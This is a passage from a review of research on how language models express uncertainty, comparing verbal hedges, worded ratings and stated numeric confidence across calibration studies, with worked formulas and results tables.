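### A distribution instead of a point

Giving each phrase a range of values can preserve the disagreement among readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a larger sum $\alpha+\beta$ means closer agreement among readers. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both have a mean of 0.70, but their standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.05.

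The spread then becomes part of the score. If $p$ is the probability that a randomly chosen reader takes from the phrase and $y$ is the outcome, the expected Brier score is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2]=\text{Var}(p)+(\mathbb{E}[p]-y)^2$$

For a right answer, the vaguer phrase scores 0.109 and the clearer one 0.092. Treating each phrase as a single probability would give both a score of 0.090 and hide the penalty for vagueness.

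A weakness of Yeh and colleagues' method is that the spread of scores for each phrase comes from language models. One model wrote 20 sentences for each phrase around uncheckable statements such as "The neighbour is home", and three small models scored each sentence three times. The resulting distribution shows how much the three models' scores vary, which need not resemble how much people's vary. The average scores had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings on Tao and colleagues' test set. But the scoring prompt included reference values from Tao and colleagues' human ratings, which had already lost most of the disagreement between raters.

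### Values fitted to the model's own answers

A model might use "perhaps" oddly but consistently, in which case its hedges could be informative even if a table based on human judgements gives them the wrong probabilities. Duan and colleagues tested this by fitting a value for each phrase to a model's own right and wrong answers, using 300 questions per dataset. The procedure searches for the values that best predict correctness, while pulling the values of similarly worded phrases together so that rare phrases don't get extreme ones. The prompt asked for hedges and included a list of phrases and five worked examples.

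For GPT-4o on science questions, "very likely" scored 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and "almost certain" scored 0.677, compared with 0.920. "I think" scored higher for the model, at 0.710 compared with 0.630. These levels may not be true probabilities, because the published values run from exactly 0 for "likely" to exactly 1 for "absolutely certain", as they would if they had been rescaled. A true value of 0 would mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it said "likely". The order of the phrases is more trustworthy, but it is still strange, because "I think" ranks far above "very likely".

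The order in which a table ranks hedges can by itself change whether they appear to separate right answers from wrong ones. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o's hedges had an AUROC of 0.41 when scored with the human table, which is worse than chance, and about 0.60 with the fitted values. Still, the human table beat chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset that Duan and colleagues tried first.

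Probabilities fitted to hedges on one dataset transfer poorly to others. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) scored each phrase by the accuracy of the answers that contained it, for seven models and seven datasets. The average ECE was 8.2% on new questions from the same dataset and 17.7% on other datasets. Stated numbers, which the researchers left uncorrected, had an ECE of 16.6%. A hedge's value mostly rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the dataset, so "fairly certain" corresponded to a higher probability on easy questions than on hard ones. The ranking of the phrases also changed, with an average correlation of only 0.21 between datasets.

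In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether hedges track the agreement among a model's sampled answers, regardless of whether those answers are correct. They used 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. The value assigned to a phrase from one part of a dataset differed from the agreement in another part by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When the value was applied to other datasets, the average difference was 0.12 to 0.29.

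Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase, and the ranking looked much more stable than in the earlier study, with a correlation of at least 0.68 for most models. Leaving out that category lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, whether an answer contains a hedge seems to be a fairly dependable signal, while the choice of hedge adds much less. A complicated table may therefore gain little over simply separating hedged from unhedged answers.

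### How models read and choose probability words

A language-model judge needs to understand probability words much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 words into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the results with human averages from 20 older studies. As a group, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They read most of the other words as more probable than people do. The widest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people, though people are known to disagree among themselves about that word. A judge with this bias would rate a hedging model as more confident than a human reader would.

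Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converts between numbers and phrases consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. For four small models the average difference was more than 26 points, which is worse than always answering 50. Yeh and colleagues used close relatives of two of these small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, as scorers, although the reference values in their prompt may have helped those scorers.

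In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) studied how models turn known probabilities into words, the reverse of scoring a hedge. They gave nine models 100 sampled risk estimates for an event such as a flood. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, then one of seven for how certain the prediction was. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and measured whether stronger phrases went with higher values, with a penalty for phrases the model never used. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and Qwen3-32B 0.78, and most of the smaller models did worse. For certainty, no model scored above 0.40. Supplying the summary statistics did not help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words. Part of the difficulty also comes from how certainty was defined, since GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when the researchers measured certainty by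 the variance of the estimates instead.

The two studies suggest errors in opposite directions. Petridis and colleagues infer that people will underestimate the probability behind a model's hedge, because the model attaches higher numbers to the same words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the phrases models chose with expert scales and found that the models tended to overstate the likelihood. GPT-5.4's average bias was only 0.01, so this may be a problem mainly for smaller models. In any case, asking a model what "likely" means is not a reliable way to learn how it uses the word.

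The judge's own knowledge can also affect the score. According to Petridis and colleagues, earlier research by Belem and colleagues found that models give the same phrase a higher probability when it is attached to a statement they would rate as true, and that this effect is much larger in models than in people. A judge that can answer a trivia question may therefore score "probably 1903" (the correct answer) above "probably 1905". This would raise AUROC even though the hedges are identical, so the hedging model's result would partly reflect the judge's knowledge. Replacing the answer with a placeholder before passing the sentence to the judge would remove most of this risk.

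## Do models hedge when they are unsure, if nobody asks?

They usually do not. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models without mentioning confidence. The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Even Gemma fell well short of OpenAI's 2025 rule that an assistant should express doubt whenever doing so would affect what the user does.

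The models were more likely to be wrong when they hedged. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and 64% of hedged answers were wrong, against 40% of unhedged ones. But the AUROC for using hedges to tell wrong answers from right ones was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Hedges were so rare that if you paired a right answer with a wrong one, about 70% of the time both would be hedged or neither would. A person who checked only the hedged answers would have checked about 17% of all the answers and found about a quarter of the errors.

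The study also tested the models on questions they could answer only by guessing. It removed a key detail from each original question, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions, compared with 22% for the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions included a stated assumption or a note that something was missing.

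These figures depend on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so a broader definition would find more hedging. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged extra words, and ran them with little or no reasoning before the answer. They tested no proprietary models.

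Older studies found even less hedging. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked five Gemini and GPT models for one-sentence answers and found no expressions of uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models from 2023. With a plain prompt, about 5% of the answers contained a phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty. The studies' questions and counting rules differ too much to show whether newer models hedge more.

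When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express their confidence, the share of answers that did so rose to 65%, but the models used more phrases of certainty than of doubt. Of the answers with a phrase of certainty, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of those with a phrase of doubt. The wording separated good answers from bad ones to some extent, but it conveyed far too much confidence.

Readers treat a missing hedge as a sign of confidence. In a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw hard trivia questions with only the opening words of a model's reply and chose whether to rely on it. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings such as "I'm certain it's".

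### Hedges and general disclaimers

A hedge helps a reader when it applies to a particular claim. In "The Tour de France is a bicycle race, and I think it began in 1903", the doubt applies to the date. A general notice that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every claim the model makes, so it cannot help readers decide what to check.

Models may often add warnings but still seldom hedge. Sadi and colleagues asked the same five models 50 harmless questions related to safety, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. When the user gave no identity, 90.8% of the replies contained a safety caveat. These caveats concern danger rather than whether the answer is true, so counting them as hedges would greatly overstate how often models express uncertainty.

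### Comparing wording with sampling agreement

Researchers can also test whether a model hedges when its own repeated answers disagree, instead of comparing hedges with correct answers as the studies so far do. Yona and colleagues proposed a score for this, which *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied to 19 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on ten datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

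A judge model scores the decisiveness of each claim in an answer, much as in the method described earlier. The researchers then collect 20 more answers to the same question. The judge decides whether each of these supports the claim (scored 0), contradicts it (1) or does neither (0.5), and one minus the average is the model's confidence in the claim. The faithfulness of an answer with $N$ claims is

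$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{dec}_n-\text{conf}_n\right|$$

Suppose the judge rates the two claims in the Tour de France sentence at 1.0 and 0.8. All 20 extra answers support the first claim, but only ten support the date and the other ten contradict it. The confidences are then 1.0 and 0.5, the gaps are 0 and 0.3, and the faithfulness is 0.85. Without "I think", the faithfulness would be 0.75.

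A simple average over many answers would give a high score to a model that is nearly always consistent, because such a model has little need to hedge. Yona and colleagues therefore divide the answers into ten bins by confidence and weight each bin equally. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges scores 0.5.

The judge's ratings are only a rough guide to how people interpret an answer. In an earlier version of the study by Liu, Yona and colleagues, the judge's ratings had correlations of 0.64 to 0.68 with human ratings. The scoring method from 2024 reached at most 0.21 in one of the same tests. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a misconception that a model repeats consistently and states without hedging counts as perfectly faithful.

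### Ordinary and metacognitive prompts

When not asked to express uncertainty, every model scored close to 0.5 or below. Average decisiveness was often near 1.0 even when a model's repeated answers disagreed a lot. Liu, Yona and colleagues then tried four short prompts asking for uncertainty, ranging from a direct instruction to a request to express it as a person would. The table gives average scores for six of the models. The last column uses whichever prompt scored best on each dataset. This is a generous test, because a user could not know in advance which prompt to choose.

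| Model | No request for doubt | Best ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.55 |

No single wording worked best for every model. On three trivia-style datasets, worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of five models slightly, by 0.02 to 0.08 over the direct instruction.

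Liu, Yona and colleagues got larger gains from what they call metacognitive prompts, after the psychological term for awareness of one's own thinking. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's question. The main version describes the answering model as highly sensitive to its own confidence and gives examples of uncertain language. These prompts raised a model's average score by up to 0.30 compared with no request, and by up to 0.24 compared with the direct instruction. Changing the wording made little difference, but without the metacognitive part the gains were no longer consistent. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time.

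The prompts also affected refusals, which rose from about 1% with no request to about 7% with the direct instruction, but only to about 2% with the metacognitive prompts. Liu, Yona and colleagues report that the metacognitive prompts largely preserved accuracy, but they compare them with the direct instruction, under which models had already lost some right answers by refusing. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues later acknowledged, in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), that metacognitive prompting lowers task accuracy and depends on how well a model follows instructions.

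There is a more serious problem with the score itself. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* makes the same assumption. That is correct for a model that is always decisive, but not for one that hedges everything mildly. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the score is

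$$\text{cMFG}=1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

This gives 0.50 for $d=1$, 0.66 for $d=0.8$ and 0.75 for $d=0.5$. "I think" scores 0.8 in the widely used judging prompt described earlier. A model that began every answer with "I think" could therefore score 0.66, higher than any average in the table, without helping the reader know which answers to doubt.

Some of the gains from prompting may therefore come from hedging more often rather than hedging the right answers. The 2024 results also suggest this. A request to hedge raised Gemini Ultra's score from 0.54 to 0.70 on questions about obscure subjects, the study's largest gain. But when Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of their best combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the correlation was weak. The models still hedged some answers they gave consistently and stated others without hedging when their samples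 disagreed.

### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

In two studies described in the previous section, the numeric value assigned to a hedge was more stable within a dataset than across datasets. Liu, Zong and colleagues based these values on accuracy, and Liu and Cohan based them on sampling agreement. Both studies asked models to hedge, so they show how informative a model's hedges would be if it used them more often.

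Several of the seven metrics in each study measure how much the phrases differ from one another. One is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, for the values of all phrases within a dataset. Liu, Zong and colleagues found an average of 0.20, and the 13 models in the 2026 study ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. At 0.08, phrases with an average confidence of 0.80 would have a standard deviation of only 0.064. Liu, Zong and colleagues also found that at least one common phrase had an accuracy below 10% in only 4 of their 49 combinations of model and dataset, so the models had almost no wording that reliably marked an answer as wrong.

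A narrow range can make phrases look more stable than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error (0.12) when Liu and Cohan applied its phrase values to other datasets, but it also tied for the narrowest spread (0.08). If all phrases mean about the same thing, those meanings can't change much from one dataset to another. Still, larger models tended to show several distinct levels of confidence within their narrow range, while smaller ones had one main cluster.

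Both studies also measured the correlation between a phrase's value and the model's accuracy on the dataset. The average correlation was 0.76 in the 2025 study and above 0.6 for seven of the 13 models in the 2026 study. A user who asks both easy and hard questions therefore cannot tell which value of "probably" applies.

Liu and Cohan repeated part of their test with a metacognitive prompt on four models. The spread between phrases shrank for all four; for Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.29 to 0.13. So the prompt that improves cMFG seems to make the choice of phrase less informative about the model's consistency. This is another reason to doubt that the improvement is mainly in discrimination.

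### Why the hedges are missing

One possible reason models don't hedge is the text they learn from. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models that had not been trained on human feedback. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, where hedges are rare, expressed uncertainty in at most 0.7% of cases, even when inventing facts about impossible events. No model hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. The result suggests that learning to predict text does not by itself teach a model to hedge about what it doesn't know, though the tests used only 10 to 30 questions per language and the models were far weaker than current assistants.

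Training on human feedback may then discourage what hedging models do. Developers commonly collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after this training. When asked to express their confidence, the earlier versions used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, while the later versions used more phrases of certainty.

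They also tested an open reward model with openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, phrases of certainty 0.82 and phrases of doubt -1.86. The difference was much smaller in the human choices from four public datasets used to train the model. Phrases of doubt appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt rather than favoured confidence. However, they may have rejected the hedged answers because those answers were worse, not because they were hedged.

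Feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because the models' wording was already a poor match for their confidence before they were trained on preferences. Liu, Yona and colleagues scored this match for Tulu 3 8B at three stages of training. When not asked to express doubt, the model scored 0.40 after learning from example answers, 0.40 after training on preferences and 0.38 at the end. Two base models, which had no assistant training, scored 0.45 and 0.47, slightly below their finished versions.

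Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ on average and declining earns zero, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. The average score for answering becomes

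$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs three points, so a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 by answering and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of this work, has evidence that the incentive to guess affects comparisons between real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. In another experiment, four frontier models answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors for all four models but also reduced their accuracy, so a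 developer choosing by accuracy would reject the method. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it has shaped any model's training.

The grading argument explains missing refusals better than missing hedges. A grader who looks only at an answer's content gives "I think it was 1903" the same score as "It was 1903", so the hedge makes no difference. A hedge does lower the score when the grader reacts to the wording, as language models often do when they act as judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases about confidence that did not affect whether an answer was correct, and found that most judges gave such answers lower scores, especially when the phrases expressed doubt. The effect was smaller in larger models.

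## Does asking for a number beat hedging?

Asking for a number usually shows which answers to doubt better than default hedging does, because most default answers contain no hedge. The results are much closer when the model is asked to hedge. In the largest direct comparison, requested hedging had a lower calibration error than numbers in 15 of 18 cases, but numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better in 11 of the 18. The lower calibration error is less useful if the model just sounded less sure of everything instead of hedging the answers most likely to be wrong.

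### Early tests on GPT-3, ChatGPT and Claude

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to rate its confidence in its own answers to arithmetic questions. They first recorded how often GPT-3 got each type of question right. One version of the model then learned to write that accuracy as a number, such as "61%". The other learned to write one of five words, each covering a fifth of the scale and scored at its midpoint (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%). Both versions rated the same set of original GPT-3 answers.

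Each version was trained on one group of tasks and tested on different ones. The "multi-answer" questions, such as "Name any prime number below 208", have many correct answers. The last column shows the score from giving every answer the same confidence, chosen to fit the training tasks.

| Trained on | Tested on | Brier score, numbers | Brier score, words | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
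| Addition and subtraction | Multi-answer | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.341 |
| Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.153 |
| Multiplication and division | Addition and subtraction | 0.170 | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| Multiplication and division | Multi-answer | 0.363 | 0.305 | 0.401 |

Words scored better than numbers in three of the four tests, but numbers scored much better in the fourth, and Lin and colleagues concluded that the two forms perform similarly. The experiment is weak evidence about hedging because the five "words" were the names john, sam, matt, dan and tom, which Lin and colleagues found worked very slightly better than labels from "lowest" to "highest". In effect, they compared a five-step scale with one of about a hundred steps, and the extra steps brought no consistent benefit.

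In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B without further training. The questions came from TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). One prompt asked for a guess and the probability that it was right. Another asked for a guess and a phrase from a fixed list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". Tian and colleagues converted each phrase to a probability using the University of Illinois survey.

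That second prompt produces a worded rating, which differs from a hedge because the model has to choose a phrase for every answer, including those it would otherwise have stated without a hedge. Both prompts force the model to choose a level of confidence, so comparing worded ratings with numbers tests only the form of the reply.

Five models and three datasets make 15 comparisons. The table counts how often each form came out ahead in the published results.

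| Measure | Numbers better | Words better |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 7 | 8 |
| ECE, with the number prompt asking for four guesses instead of one | 13 | 2 |
| ECE, with each phrase scored by its accuracy on other questions | 3 | 12 |
| Brier score after a one-parameter correction | 12 | 3 |
| Selective accuracy | 11 | 4 |

Without extra prompting or recalibration, numbers and verbal hedges had similar expected calibration error (ECE). Numbers did much better when the model had to consider alternative answers first, and hedges did much better when the researchers recalibrated the phrases but not the numbers. A study could therefore report a clear ECE advantage for either form using ordinary methods.

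The last two rows are more favourable to numbers. The one-parameter correction, temperature scaling, stretches or shrinks all of a method's confidences together, which removes much of any general overconfidence. Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the answers that remain after the least confident ones are discarded, averaged over every possible cut-off. Like AUROC, it rises with better ranking, but it also rises with overall accuracy. Numbers had higher selective accuracy than even the recalibrated phrases in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Tian and colleagues concluded that models can express uncertainty with numbers as well as or better than with words, which fits the ranking results but somewhat overstates the ECE results.

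Their main finding compared stated numbers with sampling agreement rather than with hedges. They generated ten answers and counted how often the most common one appeared, to estimate what they call the model's conditional probability. Stated numbers had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons and required a small fraction of the computation.

### Hedges as users see them

Tao and colleagues tested hedges inside ordinary answers, which neither study did. They used three prompts, each of which limited the answer to one sentence. The first did not mention confidence, so it measured default hedging. The second added an instruction to convey any uncertainty by "precisely hedging this answer". The third asked for a confidence score between 0 and 100. Their trained mapper converted the hedged and unhedged sentences into probabilities.

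Eleven models answered SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Four of these models also answered NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into a search engine, and three answered 1,000 questions from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. The table shows some of the resulting 18 pairs of model and dataset, with the average over all 18 in the last row.

| Model and dataset | ECE: default / requested / number | AUROC: default / requested / number |
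|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 0.484 / 0.342 / 0.289 | 0.759 / 0.808 / 0.808 |
| GPT-5-mini, NQ-Open | 0.254 / 0.211 / 0.322 | 0.543 / 0.602 / 0.739 |
| GPT-5-mini, PopQA | 0.292 / 0.231 / 0.327 | 0.567 / 0.665 / 0.791 |
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 0.471 / 0.467 / 0.431 | 0.504 / 0.528 / 0.723 |
| Llama 4 Scout, SimpleQA | 0.717 / 0.502 / 0.807 | 0.499 / 0.598 / 0.638 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SimpleQA | 0.542 / 0.196 / 0.495 | 0.616 / 0.818 / 0.492 |
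| Average of 18 pairs | 0.485 / 0.363 / 0.509 | 0.561 / 0.665 / 0.675 |

Default hedging ranked answers barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.56, which matches the figure that Sadi and colleagues found with different models and questions. Asking for a number raised AUROC in 17 of the 18 pairs but lowered ECE in only six, all on SimpleQA. A developer who replaced default hedging with numbers would usually learn more about which answers to check, but the stated confidence would often be further from the model's actual accuracy than before.

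Requested hedging improved on default hedging in all 18 pairs, on both AUROC and ECE. On average, its AUROC was only 0.01 below that of numbers, and its ECE was much lower. Much of the benefit that studies attribute to numbers may therefore come from asking about confidence at all.

The averages don't show how often the two measures favored different methods. In nine of the 18 pairs, requested hedging had the lower ECE and numbers had the higher AUROC. Requested hedging did better on both measures in six pairs, and numbers did better on both in two. In the remaining pair, GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, numbers had the lower ECE and the AUROCs differed by 0.0003. Several other margins are also small, and Tao and colleagues' tables have no confidence intervals. The totals depend heavily on SimpleQA, which supplies 11 of the 18 pairs.

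Sampling agreement was the strongest method overall. Tao and colleagues tested it on 16 of the pairs, leaving out GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. It averaged an ECE of 0.324 and an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.366 and 0.664 for requested hedging and 0.515 and 0.683 for stated numbers on the same pairs. Its ECE was lower than that of stated numbers in 15 of the 16 pairs, which reverses the result from 2023. The two studies used different models and mostly different questions, so the change has no simple explanation. Token probability, which was available for three open models, ranked answers better than stated numbers in seven of eight pairs.

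### Lower confidence or better confidence?

As an earlier example showed, a prompt can lower an overconfident model's ECE just by making it sound less sure. If the model is overconfident at every level, the ECE formula reduces to

$$\text{ECE}=\text{average confidence}-\text{overall accuracy}$$

Requested hedging may have worked this way for GPT-5-mini on NQ-Open, where Tao and colleagues report that it got nearly 60% of questions right. If its accuracy was the same under all three prompts and it was overconfident throughout, the ECE figures imply an average confidence of about 0.81 for requested hedging, 0.85 for default hedging and 0.92 for numbers. Subtracting 0.11 from every stated number would then lower the numbers' ECE to that of requested hedging without changing their AUROC, which was 0.739, against 0.602 for the hedges. The pattern is more extreme for Llama 4 Scout. Its ECE of 0.807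 means it must have stated very high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong, yet its numbers still ranked those answers better than its hedges did.

The ECE result still matters to someone who reads a single reply, because they have no answer key to correct the numbers with. For them, a phrase that sounds like 80% is less misleading than a stated 92%. But the phrase's advantage should shrink or reverse on easy questions.

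The comparison with default hedging also depends heavily on the score the mapper gives a flat statement. Suppose the mapper scores "He was 20" at 0.90, and the same model states 98% when asked for a number. Default hedging then has an advantage of 0.08 on ECE, even though the model's default answer contained no hedge. The average gap between the two in the table is only 0.024, so the table does not show that default answers express the right level of confidence more accurately than numbers do.

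### What refusals could explain

Claude Sonnet 4 seems to be the best case for hedging. The request to hedge cut its ECE from 0.542 to 0.196 and raised its AUROC from 0.616 to 0.818, while its stated numbers were no better than chance. However, Tao and colleagues left refusals out of ECE and counted them as zero confidence in AUROC. If a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions it would have got wrong, refuses none that it would have got right, and gives all its remaining answers the same confidence, then

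$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{r}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.818 requires $r=0.64$. A model that refused 64% of its would-be errors could match Claude's score without a single informative hedge.

Refusals could also produce most of the improvement in ECE. If a model got 30 of 100 questions right, expressed 84% confidence in every answer, and then refused to answer 45 of the 70 questions it had got wrong, its ECE would fall from 0.54 to 0.29.

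It is uncertain whether this happened, because the results tables don't show how often each prompt led to a refusal. But the results for the four models that answered both SimpleQA and NQ-Open suggest it may have. On SimpleQA, where refusals are probably more common, requested hedging had the higher AUROC for three of the four models, in one case by the 0.0003 mentioned above. On NQ-Open, numbers had the higher AUROC for all four. Liu, Yona and colleagues found that refusals rose after a direct instruction to express doubt, in a different set of models. A rise of that size would be too small to explain Claude's result, but it could change which method had the higher AUROC in some of the close comparisons.

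A person who wants to avoid errors may be glad that the instruction made Claude decline more questions. But that is a reason to tell models they may decline, and a prompt that asks for a number could say that too.

The three prompts also produced separate answers, so a difference in accuracy between them could pass for a difference in calibration.

### Reasoning before the answer

Tao and colleagues ran GPT-5 on SimpleQA with minimal reasoning effort, where it produced no hidden reasoning before answering, and with moderate effort, the default, where it produced roughly 1,000 tokens per question. They report that reasoning improved the calibration of the numbers and substantially improved both default and requested hedging. They infer that reasoning helps the model choose more accurate hedges.

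Part of the effect may simply come from better accuracy. Reasoning can help a model get more questions right, and if an overconfident model does so without becoming more confident, its ECE falls. Tian and colleagues found no improvement in the calibration of stated confidence when they asked 2023 models to reason step by step, but those models had not been trained to reason at length.

The finding matters mainly because Tao and colleagues tested the other models with little or no reasoning. They set it to minimal for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, to low for OpenAI's two open models, and off for Claude Sonnet 4 and the largest Qwen model. Many people now use assistants that reason by default. The comparison between hedges and numbers might be the same for those assistants if reasoning helps both equally, but we can't tell from these models' results.

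### Numbers against worded ratings in newer models

Wang and Zhang repeated Tian and colleagues' comparison within a much larger evaluation of 24 methods. They tested two small Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-5-mini on 500 questions from each of four datasets. The questions were open-ended in TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts), and CoQA (questions asked in a conversation about a passage), and multiple choice in TruthfulQA. The models reasoned step by step under every method, which removes one weakness of the earlier tests.

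The table gives averages over the models. In the third row, the prompt makes the model list several candidate answers and divide its confidence among them. In the last two rows, the researchers asked each question five times, averaged the confidence of answers with the same meaning, and kept the answer with the highest average.

| Method | Open answers: AUROC / ECE | Multiple choice: AUROC / ECE |
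|---|---|---|
| Worded rating | 0.698 / 0.254 | 0.746 / 0.199 |
| One number | 0.722 / 0.235 | 0.758 / 0.173 |
| Numbers for several candidates | 0.771 / 0.141 | 0.795 / 0.089 |
| Worded rating, five samples | 0.790 / 0.146 | 0.782 / 0.161 |
| One number, five samples | 0.808 / 0.121 | 0.809 / 0.110 |

Numbers were slightly better than worded ratings on every average. Changing from words to a number raised AUROC on open answers by 0.02. Asking for several candidates raised it by a further 0.05, and averaging five samples of a single number raised it by 0.09. A developer would gain more from either of these methods than from switching from words to numbers.

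The result also varied by model. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, numbers had the lower ECE on all four datasets. For the two small Qwen models, words had the lower ECE in six of the eight comparisons. Numbers had the higher AUROC in seven of eight comparisons for the larger pair and four of eight for the smaller pair.

Differences in accuracy explain much of DeepSeek's result. On CoQA, it got 92.4% of the questions right with the numeric prompt and 83.2% with the worded one, while its ECE was 0.065 with numbers and 0.149 with words. Accuracy therefore fell by 9.2 points and ECE rose by 8.4, and on each of the four datasets the fall in accuracy was at least as large as the rise in ECE. For an overconfident model, this means that the worded ratings were no more confident than the numbers, but the answers they accompanied were less accurate. Wang and Zhang describe the differences in accuracy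 as generally small, which is true of the averages (69.7% with one number and 68.8% with a worded rating on open answers) but not of this model.

GPT-5-mini provides cleaner evidence for numbers. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.118 with a number and 0.233 with words, even though it was slightly more accurate with the worded prompt (64.0% against 62.4%). On CoQA, where it answered about 95% of the questions correctly, its ECE was 0.010 with a number and 0.054 with words. So numbers can beat words in level as well as in ranking when the model is strong and the questions are within its ability.

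Wang and Zhang say words did worse than numbers because phrases are hard to convert into scores. This explanation fits the differences in ECE better than those in AUROC, which depends only on the order of the phrases. Ties between answers with the same phrase could also explain part of the gap in AUROC.

Their findings conflict with those of Tao and colleagues, who found that numbers usually gave a worse ECE than hedging. The kind of wording probably explains some of the conflict. Tao and colleagues let the model choose whether to hedge, and it could refuse to answer without worsening its ECE. A worded rating allows neither, because every answer gets a phrase from a fixed list. The questions also differ, since SimpleQA is unusually hard and a cautious tone helps there.

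### Do the two forms express the same confidence?

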